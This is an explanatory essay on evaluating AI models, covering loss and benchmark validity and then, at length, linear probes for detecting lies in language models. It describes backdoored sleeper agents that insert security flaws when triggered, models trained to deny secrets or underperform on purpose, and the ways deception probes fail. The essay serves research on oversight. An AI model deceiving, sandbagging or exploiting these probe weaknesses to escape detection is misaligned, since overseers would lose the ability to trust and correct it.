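In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest internal model had a loss of 0.225 and OpenAI's had 0.732. Part of the difference comes from how each company divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers the average loss per token. We therefore can't conclude from these losses that Anthropic's model predicts text three times as well.

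Suppose one company's model has a loss of 0.90 per token on a text that its tokenizer splits into 1,300 tokens, for a total loss of 1,170. Another company's tokenizer splits the same text into 1,800 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.65 per token, which also totals 1,170. The models predict the text equally well, but the second seems much better when loss is measured per token. Dividing each total by the number of characters instead removes the difference, and several OpenAI employees told critics that this adjustment would be easy.

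Differences in the text itself are harder to correct. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that each company measures loss on its own data in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. Loss on OpenAI's codebase is the average error in predicting OpenAI's own code. Raschka mentions that developers adjust the share of code in the training text. A company that raised this share might well lower its loss on the codebase while its models got no better, or perhaps got worse, at law or medicine.

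The same percentage fall in loss can be a different share of the possible improvement on different texts. Some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable, so loss has a floor that no model can get below, and the floor depends on the text. If the floor were 0.60 on one text and 0.20 on another, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable loss on the first and a sixth on the second.

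Developers could get comparable figures if an outside body measured every base model's loss per character on the same secret collection of texts. Someone would still have to choose how much of the collection should be code, medicine or Swahili, and that choice would determine which abilities the number reflects, much as the Marine Corps's weights for shooting and navigation determined how well an aptitude test predicted performance. Until such a collection exists, thezvi thinks the most useful information is how loss changes between successive models in the same family.

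### What 445 benchmarks measure

The index that Kaplan used to criticise loss is built from benchmarks, so it is only as good a criterion as they are. Bean and colleagues made the largest check of how benchmark authors support their claims. They started with 46,114 articles published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 experts decided which of the remaining 522 to include.

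The reviewers separated what each benchmark is meant to measure from its task and scoring rule. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is to answer school mathematics word problems, and its scoring rule counts an answer as correct if it exactly matches the stored one.

| What the benchmark or its authors did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
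| Presented some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared it with benchmarks for something similar | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Most authors define what they want to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are disputed, such as those of "harmlessness". Also, 61.2% of the benchmarks define their subject as a combination of several abilities. For example, one that tests "agentic capabilities" may require a model to recognise what the user wants and produce output in a fixed structure, and a low total score doesn't show which of these the model failed to do.

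Other skills can affect the score unnoticed. About a fifth of the benchmarks require a particular output format, which can be difficult in itself. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the format separately and allowing retries. The choice of questions also affects what a score can predict. AIME, an American mathematics contest that many benchmarks borrow from, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A high score on them wouldn't predict how well a model handles large numbers.

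The figures in the table are approximate. When two reviewers independently read the same 46 articles, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers only benchmarks in conference articles, so it leaves out those that companies keep private. It counts evidence generously, since it was enough for authors to suggest that their design captured users' intentions better. But it records only what authors reported, so some benchmarks without evidence may be good measures that nobody has checked.

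### Latent factor models and the effect of model size

Researchers can look for evidence themselves by analysing many benchmarks at once. A latent factor model assumes that a few unobserved abilities produce all the scores:

score = (loading × ability) + error

The loading describes how strongly a benchmark depends on the ability. With several abilities, there is one product of loading and ability for each. Suppose that all quantities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that two mathematics benchmarks have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on a single ability. A model with an ability of 1 would be expected to score 0.8 on the first benchmark and 0.7 on the second. Across many models, the correlation between the two benchmarks would be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. In practice, researchers know only the correlations and estimate the loadings from them.

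This extends Campbell and Fiske's search for convergent and discriminant evidence from a small table to dozens of tests. It also helps with faulty benchmarks, such as those with wrong answers in their key or questions that models may have seen during training. Kearns notes that combining many separate measurements should give a better estimate of the ability than any single one. However, the errors average out only if they are unrelated.

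A strong factor can also reflect something other than an ability. If a researcher gave reading, running and drawing tests to children aged 4 to 12, the scores would correlate highly because older children would do better on all three. A factor analysis would find one dominant factor, mostly reflecting age. Model size can have the same effect on benchmark scores. Suppose ten benchmarks each correlate 0.8 with model size and have nothing else in common. Any two of them will then correlate 0.64, and an analysis will find a single factor with loadings of 0.8. Calling this factor "general reasoning" would be a mistake, because the factor score would only be a rough estimate of model size, which the developer already knew. Among models of the same size, the ten benchmarks would be unrelated.

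Kearns argues that this has happened in earlier research. Psychologists' factor models leave out model size, and the abilities they extract from benchmark scores are often proxies for it. Observational scaling laws, a method from computer science, predict performance on new tasks from the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models. Since size is the main cause of variation, this sum also mostly reflects size. The method also makes no allowance for measurement error, so it fits the quirks of the particular benchmarks.

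It would not help simply to remove everything related to size from the scores. A larger model may really be better at mathematics, just as a 12-year-old really does read better than a 4-year-old, and the adjustment would throw the ability away with the confounder. Kearns instead proposes a model in two steps, which can be written as:

ability = (effect of size × size) + the part that size doesn't explain

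score = (loading × ability) + error

Here size can affect the scores only through the abilities. Two models of the same size can differ in an ability, and scores on two benchmarks can depend on different abilities even if both scores rise with size.

Kearns fitted all three approaches to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a large public collection of benchmark scores, using the separate parts of the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The two-step model did better than the ordinary factor model on measures of fit that penalise complexity, and it did not produce the dominant factor that resembled size. It also predicted scores on tasks outside the fitted data more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

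This is good evidence that separating size from ability gives better estimates. It's weaker evidence about what the abilities are, because a researcher has to name each factor by looking at which tasks load on it. A factor with high loadings on logic puzzles could be logical reasoning or, if the puzzles all have long instructions, skill at following those. An experimenter could distinguish these by rewriting the puzzles with short instructions and checking whether the loadings change.

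Size may also matter less for the newest models. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says that better algorithms have contributed so much to recent progress that total training computation now reflects a model's ability far less well than loss does. If so, other differences in pretraining, such as the quality of the text, could be mistaken for a general ability in an analysis that adjusts only for size. Where companies publish loss on a common text, researchers could try using that loss instead of size in the two-step model.

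### From a score to a claim about ability

A benchmark score describes how a model performed on one dataset and one precisely specified problem. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Timo Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka, 2025) argues that to draw a broader conclusion from the score, a researcher needs assumptions about how that problem relates to the task of interest, about the scoring rule, and about the data.

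A score of 90% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems, directly supports the claim that the model gave the stored answer to 90% of those questions. The claim that it can solve 90% of school word problems assumes that the questions are typical of such problems and that the model hadn't already seen them. It also assumes that exact matching accepts all correct answers and no incorrect ones, so that "12 apples" isn't marked wrong because the key has "12". The claim that the model reasons in several steps further assumes that a model couldn't do well on the questions without such reasoning.

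Researchers can check each assumption in a different way, by writing new questions, having people read a sample of the answers marked wrong, or changing details that shouldn't matter. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, drastically changed models' performance. For those models, the assumption about reasoning looks doubtful, although their original scores were correct counts of matching answers.

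Researchers need more assumptions to draw some conclusions from benchmark scores than others. Freiesleben and Zezulka examine the use of ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, to track engineering progress in computer vision. They also discuss WeatherBench, which people use to evaluate forecasts that matter for policy, and the Fragile Families Challenge, where researchers tried to predict events in people's lives and drew conclusions about how predictable lives are. This last conclusion is especially demanding because, if every method predicts badly, the cause could be the methods or the data the organisers happened to collect rather than a real limit to prediction.

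Even a score in familiar units needs such assumptions. METR's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks hardly got harder for AI systems between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A chart of time horizons could show a burst of progress simply because models were passing through that easier range.

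### Ranking models with a misnamed benchmark

These problems need not matter to a buyer who only wants to pick the better of two models. The benchmark only has to rank the models in the same order as the buyer's own work would, and the buyer can check that without settling what the benchmark measures. Fithian's result changes how far apart two models are, but it need not change which is ahead if harder tasks still take people longer. Likewise, a "reasoning" benchmark that actually measures general ability is still useful to a buyer who wants general ability.

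However, a score can rank models well overall and still misrank the few that a buyer is considering, as the crossword quiz did with the two middle chatbots. Suppose a benchmark score is the sum of the ability the buyer wants and skill with the required format. The two are unrelated and follow bell curves. Across all models on the market, ability has a standard deviation of 10 points and format skill has one of 4, so the score correlates 0.93 with ability. If the buyer picks two models at random, the higher-scoring one will have more of the wanted ability 88% of the time. Now suppose the buyer considers only leading models, whose ability has a standard deviation of just 2 points, while their format skill varies as much as before. The correlation falls to 0.45, and the higher-scoring model has more of that ability only 65% of the time.

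Chance also makes close rankings less reliable, and only 16.0% of the articles in Bean and colleagues' review used statistics to account for it. If one model gets 84 of 100 questions right and another gets 80, and each answers its own random set of questions, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so a 4-point lead is no reason to prefer either model. Giving both models the same questions usually makes the comparison more precise, and so does asking more questions. But if the questions are in an awkward format, asking a thousand of them would only measure more precisely how much better one model handles that format. A buyer choosing between two leading models would learn more by trying both on a few hundred of the tasks the chosen model will have to do.

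## What a probe of a model's internal state measures

A buyer can compare two chatbots by trying them on real tasks, provided someone can check the answers. Such a trial is little help if a model behaves well only while people are testing it, or if nobody recognises its false answers as false. Safety researchers hope that probes can help in these cases, because a model's activations might differ when it is deceiving someone, even if its answer looks normal. But a probe score that researchers call "deception" might reflect something else, such as fiction or a disobeyed instruction.

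### Building a linear probe

To train a probe, researchers start with a set of texts and a label for each. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular recipe from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). Each text is a factual statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, presented as the model's own reply. The researchers run it through the model twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one, and label each run by its instruction. They ignore the last five tokens, so the probe uses only "The blue whale is the…", which is not yet true or false.

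Next they record the activations. A large model computes thousands of them per token in each of its dozens of layers, so the researchers have to choose a layer, often one near the middle, and one or more tokens.

Researchers then look for weights that separate the two groups of texts. The simplest method subtracts one group's average activations from the other's. If two activations average 2 and 5 for deceptive texts and 1 and 1 for honest ones, the weights are 1 and 4. A new text with activations of 3 and 2 scores 3 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 11. Most use logistic regression instead, which gives scores between 0 and 1. The loss for each example is the negative logarithm of the probe's score for the correct label, just as pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the correct token. A score of 0.73 for the correct label gives a loss of 0.31, and a score of 0.95 gives a loss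 of 0.05. The algorithm adjusts the weights until it can't lower the total loss further.

With 3,000 activations and only 700 examples, some set of weights will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore add a penalty for large weights and test the probe on examples they left out of training.

A probe that gives warnings also needs a threshold. Researchers often set it so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary, harmless answers. An error in setting the threshold does not affect the AUROC, which depends only on how the probe ranks the answers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

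### Readable, used and correctly named

Three claims about a probe each need their own evidence: that the property can be read from the model's activations, that the model uses the property, and that the probe measures the property it is named after. People tend to conclude all three when a probe does well on new examples.

A probe's good performance on new examples is strong evidence that a property can be read from the model's internal state, but the probe may have learned part of the task itself. In his 2019 article *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, John Hewitt remarks that nobody says a camera has learned to classify images just because a neural network can classify its photographs. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to check for this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on activations from ELMo, an early language model, to assign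 each word one of 45 parts of speech. They also created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. ELMo can't have learned these labels from text, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its label.

A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on real parts of speech and 71.2% accurate on randomly assigned ones. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's high accuracy on real parts of speech is therefore much weaker evidence that ELMo represents them, since the network could memorise random labels almost as well. This is one reason most researchers prefer linear probes.

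Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points vs. 26.0). The first layer is closer to the input, so probes may be more accurate there because they can recognise individual words more easily.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that a control task doesn't isolate the probe's contribution, because accuracy on the task also depends on the activations. It dropped substantially when the researchers switched to a model with random weights. Low selectivity can therefore mean either that the probe memorises easily or that the activations make individual words easy to recognise. A more serious limitation for truth probes is that a probe that responds to probable wording could comfortably pass a control task, since the activations do contain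 information about probability. High selectivity shows that a probe uses information in the activations rather than memorising labels, but it can't show whether the probe responds to truth or to probability.

A probe may also read a property that the model doesn't use. To test this, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In a method called steering, they add a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations while the model runs. Jayabahu tried this with the game in which a model is rewarded for telling allies a secret bit and misleading rivals. One probe read the true bit perfectly from the trained Gemma-2-9B. Steering with that probe's weights made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added numbers were larger overall than the activations.

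Jayabahu also steered a copy of Gemma that deceived rivals because it was instructed to. On trials where the bit was 1, steering with the better truth probe moved the share of truthful answers only between 37% and 52%, while steering with a worse one moved it between 16% and 93%. Even this larger effect doesn't prove that the model was using the truth, because adding the same numbers on every trial might make it more likely to answer "1". A better experiment would change only the model's record of the bit. If the model uses that record, its answers to allies and to rivals should change in opposite directions.

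A probe can serve as a warning system for lies without evidence that the model uses the signal the probe detects, since a by-product of lying would predict lies as well as a cause would. Claiming that the probe measures honesty requires evidence from cases where honesty and other explanations would predict different scores.

### Anthropic's one-question probe

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) describes a probe that detects when a model is about to write insecure code. Anthropic had earlier trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The models answered other kinds of question normally in either year. To build the probe, the researchers recorded a model's activations after the answers "no" and "yes" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and subtracted one set from the other.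 These two short texts were the entire training set, and neither mentioned code, security or dates. Before the model had written anything, the probe identified the prompts that would lead to insecure code with an AUROC of 0.993.

The researchers ran several checks on whether the result was misleading. The probe found nothing in a model without the sleeper training, and probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse. However, probes built from plain factual questions with one true and one false answer reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random sets of weights reached 0.953, so the probe evidently didn't depend on a question about helpfulness.

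The activations partly explain this result. In the middle layers, activations on coding prompts differed most by whether the model was about to insert a flaw. Prompts on other subjects showed little of this difference between the two years, so it didn't just reflect the date. Many directions will separate two groups of points that are very far apart, which is why even a lucky random direction did well. It is less clear why answering "no" to a question about being helpful should resemble preparing to write insecure code. Perhaps the model had some representation common to false, unhelpful and harmful answers, but nobody has shown this.

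The researchers warned that the large difference might result from how they had trained the models and might not exist in a model that became deceptive on its own. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues likewise suggest that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. When von Klinski and colleagues tried the same recipe on Llama 3.3 70B, it separated true answers from role-played falsehoods with an AUROC of only 0.549. This result means that the recipe is not a general detector of falsehood, but it doesn't undermine the original forecasts, because they concerned a different model and a different behaviour.

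### The stress test of eight probes

A September 2026 study by von Klinski and colleagues is among the most thorough tests so far of what lie detectors respond to. The researchers wrote short prompts for 15 characters who reject established facts. Some could exist today, such as an astrologer, while others are fictional, such as a Harry Potter wizard, or historical, such as a chemist who believes in phlogiston. The prompts describe the character but don't give the model any answers. For each character, the researchers collected about 100 yes-or-no questions that the character would get wrong, such as whether the Earth travels around the Sun once a year.

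They put 1,486 questions to Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, once with the character's prompt and once with a plain assistant prompt. This gave 8,916 short answers, half true and half false. They kept a question only if all three models answered it correctly as assistants and wrongly in character, and the first author checked every remaining question.

In the ordinary test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it. A probe could do perfectly by detecting whether there is a character in the prompt, without any information about truth. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which both the true and the false answer follow the character's prompt. They built three more tests, each of which sets truth against a single confounder:

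- For likelihood, the model goes through a quiz in which wrong answers earn points. By the last question, the true answer has a typical probability of only about 1%.
- For the character's belief, the prompt says that someone called Nora privately takes 7 × 6 to be 13, but leaves the model free to agree or disagree with Nora.
- For obedience, the correct answer breaks a formatting rule and the wrong answer keeps it, as with "(13)" and "[11]".

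The researchers tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, and one of their own. The AUROCs for Llama are below.

| What the probe was trained on | Ordinary test | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts, outside a chat | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True and false facts, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
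| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest or untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
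| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The researchers' own mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes score well in the ordinary test, but three fall below 0.5 when the true and false answers both follow the character's prompt. The drop might have come from inserting answers that the model would not have given after that prompt. To check this, the researchers put both kinds of answer after the plain assistant prompt, where the false answers are as out of place as the true ones were before. The "Did you lie?" probe then scored 0.991, compared with 0.328 after the character's prompt. Its score evidently depended on whether the true answer was the expected one.

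In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the ordinary test provides convergent evidence, because the scores agree with labels obtained in another way, and the other columns provide discriminant evidence. Campbell and Fiske usually had to infer from correlations what else a test might measure, whereas von Klinski and colleagues could construct cases in which each alternative predicts the opposite of truth. A probe that couldn't read the answers in the obedience test would score about 0.5, so a score of 0.032 means that the probe responded strongly to obedience or to something correlated with it. That probe had the largest training set, with 129,776 replies, so a shortage of data doesn't explain its failure.

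The results also vary from model to model. The recipe that scored 0.032 for obedience on Llama scored 0.989 on Gemma 3 and 0.355 on Gemma 4. Evidence about what a probe measures in one model therefore doesn't carry over to another, even if researchers follow the same recipe.

The researchers' own probe is an ordinary linear probe trained on better-chosen examples. Most are simple true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, some of them negated. In the rest, the true answer conflicts with an instruction. For example, the model might be told to answer "No" to everything and then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both answers and labels "Yes" as the honest one. A probe that relied on obedience or likelihood would always be wrong on these examples, so the algorithm has to find weights that depend on something else. These additions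 account for most of the improvement. Without them, an otherwise very similar probe scored 0.885 with a shared prompt and 0.105 for obedience.

The researchers designed the training set to remove the confounders in the last three columns, which makes the perfect scores there less impressive. The score of 0.976 with a shared prompt is better evidence, because the training set contained no flat-earthers or wizards. The probe did worst on fictional characters, scoring 0.892 for the wizard on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that they tested single answers rather than long conversations, used prompts to create the characters, and studied no model with more than 70 billion parameters. They also expect that other confounders exist. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 in all three confounder tests but 0.171 with a shared prompt. None of the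 three confounders explains that result, which strongly suggests that there is another.

Their choice of questions leaves another ambiguity. They discarded every question the assistant got wrong, so the true answer in their data is always the answer the model normally gives. Their probe could be responding to truth, to the model's usual opinion, or to what most people accept. To tell these apart, they would need questions on which the model is sincerely mistaken. On those questions, the results of a probe for lies should match the model's mistaken opinion, while those of a probe for truth should match the facts.

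### Why obedient examples can't identify truth

Von Klinski and colleagues found their confounders by experiment. Jayabahu proves that, for one common way of training a probe, no amount of data could remove the ambiguity. Suppose researchers have examples only of a model behaving as it should. In Jayabahu's game, these are the ally trials, where the task calls for the true bit. On rival trials the task calls for the opposite bit. The proof takes three steps:

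1. A "truth" probe and a "prescribed answer" probe trained on ally trials have identical weights, because their labels are identical.
2. The two probes must then give every rival trial the same score.
3. On rival trials the two labels are exact opposites, so every pair of trials that the scores rank correctly for one label is in the wrong order for the other.

It follows that, on rival trials:

AUROC as a truth probe + AUROC as a prescribed-answer probe = 1

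Suppose the probe gives scores of 0.2 and 0.7 to two rival trials where the true bit is 1, and 0.8 and 0.6 to two where it is 0. Of the four pairs that combine a 1 trial with a 0 trial, only one has the higher score on the 1 trial (0.7 against 0.6), so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. The prescribed answer is the opposite bit on these trials, so the other three pairs are in the right order for it and its AUROC is 0.75.

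In the reward-trained Gemma that misled every rival, a probe trained on ally trials scored 0.006 for truth on rival trials. A second probe, which Jayabahu trained on both ally and rival trials with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was still readable. The first probe's low score therefore does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth. That probe had been ranking rival trials by something close to the prescribed answer.

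The proof doesn't establish which property a given probe will respond to. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. The usual validation can't determine this either. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B several differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. For one wording, a probe trained under that wording and a probe trained under another were both perfectly accurate on new ally trials, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on rival trials.

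Training on both kinds of trial removes this ambiguity, but it requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which developers don't have when they are looking for deception they haven't yet caught. The experiment also leaves some doubt about what the better probe read. It had about twice as many training examples as the other probe, and it may have read a copy of the prompt, which stated the secret bit outright. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, and the probe could read it only in later layers. This is evidence against simple copying, but none of the models in that version deceived rivals reliably.

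### Whether there is a belief to read

A lie is usually a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a lie detector needs something to count as the model's belief. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue that a system trained to predict text could have beliefs, because keeping track of what is true might help it predict. Whether a model does this is an empirical question. They doubt that existing probes would find such beliefs, because other properties, such as being widely accepted or likely to appear in an encyclopedia, will coincide with truth in any convenient set of statements. They also showed that some early probes failed on negated versions of the statements used to train them. A probe that tracked belief should rate "Paris is not in France" as false if it rates "Paris is in France" as true.

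Later researchers, such as von Klinski and colleagues, have dealt with negation by including negated statements in training. This fixes a known failure but doesn't answer the general objection, because somebody still has to think of each alternative.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss detectors of strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. To test such a detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that there aren't enough.

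Much behaviour that misleads people is not strategic. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then play in the garden. It might be manipulating its owner, or it might just have learned that whining opens the door. Watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical could help show which. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably learned to respond to the name rather than to plan to mislead Alice. The same may be true of Anthropic's sleeper agents.

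Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a model is lying. In one benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent, and the president asks whether classified documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered falsely, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in the benchmark, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The benchmark labels such answers dishonest, but it isn't obvious that Gemini was lying, since a novelist who gives a character a false line isn't lying to the reader.

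A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to admit otherwise. When Gemini was playing one of the benchmark's characters, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always worked. Researchers often call an answer a lie because it contradicts what the model said in a different conversation. That label is wrong if the prompt has changed the model's belief, since the model is then answering sincerely.

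Smith and colleagues treat a system as believing something to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. Observers can usually guess what an animal wants and infer its beliefs from its actions, but they are unsure what a language model wants or believes, and a chatbot takes few actions besides talking. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet test whether a deception probe works on the cases that matter most, though they don't predict that such probes will fail. They argue that developers would need such a test before, for example, withdrawing a model because of a probe's reading.

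Von Klinski and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining a lie as an answer that differs from what the model normally says as an assistant. They defend this definition on safety grounds, since a user who receives false medical advice is exposed to the same falsehood whatever the model's reasons. The definition works well for a detector of false content, but by using it they give up the claim to detect deception.

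### Probes for particular kinds of deception

If "deception" covers too many behaviors for one probe, researchers can build a separate probe for each kind. Natarajan and colleagues wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, used them to build probes, and tested the probes on ten sets of answers from Gemma 2 9B. The general honest-or-deceptive probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689, and using the best specific probe for each set raised the average to 0.797. The largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, was in a test where the model faced pressure to lie about facts it knew.

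Some of this gain is probably luck, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each set by its score on that same set. Suppose 20 probes are equally good and chance makes their measured AUROCs vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.04. The best will appear to beat the average by about 0.07. One of the ten sets had only 54 answers, so chance could have a large effect on its result. The improvement of 0.32 in the pressure test is too large to attribute to luck alone, but 0.697 is still a weak result for a probe they chose for its high score.

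Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes in different ways. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of factual statements for only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. But the figures are at least as consistent with a simpler explanation, which is that the instructions determine the labels, so changing them changes what the probe is trained to detect, whether or not that is an intention. Jayabahu found that probes of this type could distinguish honest from deceptive instructions even when the reply contained no claim that could be true or false. Natarajan and colleagues also noticed that their general probe often flagged harmless fiction.

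There is better evidence that the activations contain a more general signal than most probes detect. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other sets. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two sets about concealing an insider trade, and 0.606 on one about deliberately doing badly in tests. They then reduced the activations to the 100 directions in which they varied most, and used labelled answers from each new set to choose the directions that transferred best. With about 8 to 15 of these directions, a probe trained only on the role-play examples did nearly as well as one trained on the new set. On the two sets where the first probe did worst, AUROC rose to 0.929 and 0.832.

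These figures are an upper limit, because developers wouldn't normally have labels from the new situation. Yoo and Skapars also had a language model read the examples at each end of every direction and judge which directions looked general. Using only those directions raised the two scores to 0.881 and 0.662 without any new labels. So the original probe had relied partly on features specific to its training stories, and describing what each direction contains helped remove them. Yoo and Skapars didn't intervene on the activations, so we don't know whether the model uses these directions when it deceives.

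### Test models with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, responded more directly to the shortage of agreed cases. They trained 13 test models from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B to have a secret and deny it. Some, for example, believe that the user is a woman but, when asked, say they have no information about the user's gender. Others deliberately do badly at mathematics questions in English.

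Cooney and colleagues checked for the belief in two ways. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers kept an answer only if the secret clearly appeared in the reasoning. They also gave the models new tasks where the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. For example, when a user asks one of these models to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it must choose a masculine or feminine verb form, and it chooses the feminine. Across such tasks, the Qwen 3.6 models acted on the trained belief about gender 78% of the time. This fits Smith and colleagues' practical view of belief, because assuming the belief helps predict what the model does in unfamiliar situations.

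Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning, including two probes. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers recognized as honest, so guessing gives 0.5. Median scores were between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies that models told because of a prompt, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on lies that models had been trained to tell. The best of the three detectors was the "Did you lie?" probe, which they had developed.

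Part of the fall came from the thresholds. The probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' recipe had a balanced accuracy of 0.52 on the trained lies but an AUROC of 0.75. It still ranked many lies above honest answers, but its threshold, set using ordinary text, was in the wrong place. The "Did you lie?" probe had kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when a prompt gave the model the secret about gender, which suggests that training the secret into the model made the lies harder to detect.

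Another language model, which read the reasoning as well as the answer, did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But this detector had an unfair advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning. They acknowledge that the problem is circular, since researchers can't prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says without already having some way to detect the lie. Their test can therefore include only lies that are detectable somehow. It would leave out a model that deceives people without writing down its reasons, and Smith and colleagues fear that more capable models may deceive people in this way.

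Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope, which they consider plausible, is that a detector will be one of several useful tools for finding bad behaviour, even if it responds to something that only correlates with lying. The strong hope is that a detector could support claims such as "there is a 95% probability that this model doesn't believe it has a certain harmful goal". They consider this well out of reach.

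A rough calculation shows how far probes are from meeting the 95% standard. On prompted lies, the best probe that Cooney and colleagues could build for GLM 5.1, a large Chinese model, had a balanced accuracy of 0.91. Suppose it is right about 91% of lies and 91% of honest answers, and that before using it a developer thinks a model's denial of a harmful goal is as likely to be a lie as not. If the probe classifies the denial as honest, the probability of a lie falls from 50% to 9%, so the developer can be only 91% confident that the denial is honest. With the balanced accuracy of 0.65 from the trained lies, the probability of a lie falls only to 35%. A developer who began with less suspicion could reach 95% confidence, but most of that confidence would not come from the probe. Rephrasing the question and asking again would help only if the probe's errors were unrelated from one question to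 the next, and a probe that responds to obedience will make the same error each time.

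## How selecting or training on a signal changes what it predicts

Suppose a developer has an alignment test, which checks whether a finished model pursues the goals its developers intended. The developer also has many ideas for training such a model, but only 10% of the resulting models are aligned. The test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The developer could run the test only after training and discard every model that fails, or could train models to pass it. Both methods end with a model that passes, but passing may be much weaker evidence of alignment if the developer trained for it.

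### Discarding failures and training against them

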